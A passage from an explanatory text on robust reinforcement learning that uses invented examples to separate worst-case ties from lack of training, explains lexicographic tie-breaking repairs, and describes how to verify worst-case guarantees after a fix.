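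| The agent touches the stove in long runs but not in short ones, and less often after more burns | Deliberate exploration | Show the results of both actions whichever the agent picks. The touching should stop. |
| The worse action has a lower average but does better in some outcome that is still possible | Justified hedging | Remove that outcome where the agent can see it. The agent should switch. |

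Causes can also combine, as a tie and a lack of practice did in the lever game of Beukman and colleagues.

In the invented example, the low rate after an unexplained loss is evidence against a general problem with surprises. Exploration could not have been useful either, because the agent was making its last choice. The results are consistent with a tie, but also with too little practice with unexplained windfalls, since a trained agent is usually more familiar with luck it can explain.

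Testers can separate the two explanations by varying the size of the burn. With a windfall of 10, a burn of 9 leaves the worst case unchanged, while a burn of 12 lowers it to −2. A tie therefore predicts careless acts at 9 but not at 12. However, an agent with too little practice might also avoid the larger burn simply because it is larger, so testers should also combine a burn of 12 with a windfall of 20. If the careless acts return, the agent is responding to how much it can lose without lowering its worst case, as a tie predicts.

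Suppose the agent touches the stove in 23 of 300 runs when the windfall is 10 and the burn is 9, in 2 of 300 when they are 10 and 12, and in 22 of 300 when they are 20 and 12. These results (again invented) would be clear evidence of a tie. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the better action, so extra practice would help little unless the testers also changed the objective.

### Checking a repair

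A tie-breaking rule must choose only among the worst-case optimal policies. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible environments.

| Policy | Return in first environment | Return in second | Guarantee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A and B tie in the worst case, but B is better. Picking the highest total from all three would select C and halve the guarantee. The repair is therefore to find the policies with the best guarantee first, then pick the one among them with the highest total. No other policy can dominate the policy chosen this way, because one that did at least as well in both environments and better in one would have at least the same guarantee and a higher total.

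*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) describes a similar repair, proposed by Iancu and Trichakis, that optimizes for one ordinary scenario while requiring the worst case to be no worse than before. This breaks the tie between "never touch" and "touch only after the windfall" if the windfall has some probability in the chosen scenario. If that scenario contains no windfall, both return 0 in it and remain tied.

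After the repair, testers repeat the comparison of neutral and lucky runs with new lucky states, since the agent may have learned only the old ones. They should also measure how much gain the agent misses when good opportunities follow a windfall, because an agent that does nothing after good luck avoids careless actions but is too cautious.

Then they have to check the guarantee on the finished policy. In games small enough to search completely, the program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* calculates the worst case of each new strategy and rejects any that could lose more than a fixed limit. An error in the program's model of its opponent can then reduce its winnings but can't push its worst-case loss past the limit. In Leduc hold'em, the program's strategies could lose at most 0.15 per hand more than an equilibrium strategy. A method that used the same opponent model, but mixed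 in the most profitable response to it without such a check, could lose 2.04. The check covers only the strategy that was tested, so any later change requires a new check.

For a large neural network, an exact calculation is usually impossible. Testers can instead decide how large a fall in average return they would accept, then compare the old and repaired agents under attack. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the measured fall is 0.02. If the 95 percent interval runs from a gain of 0.03 to a fall of 0.07, the repair passes. If it extends to a fall of 0.3, the testers need more runs, because a fall larger than the limit is still plausible. They also have to train a new adversary against the repaired agent, because the old one learned to exploit the old agent's weaknesses and may miss any that the repair introduced.
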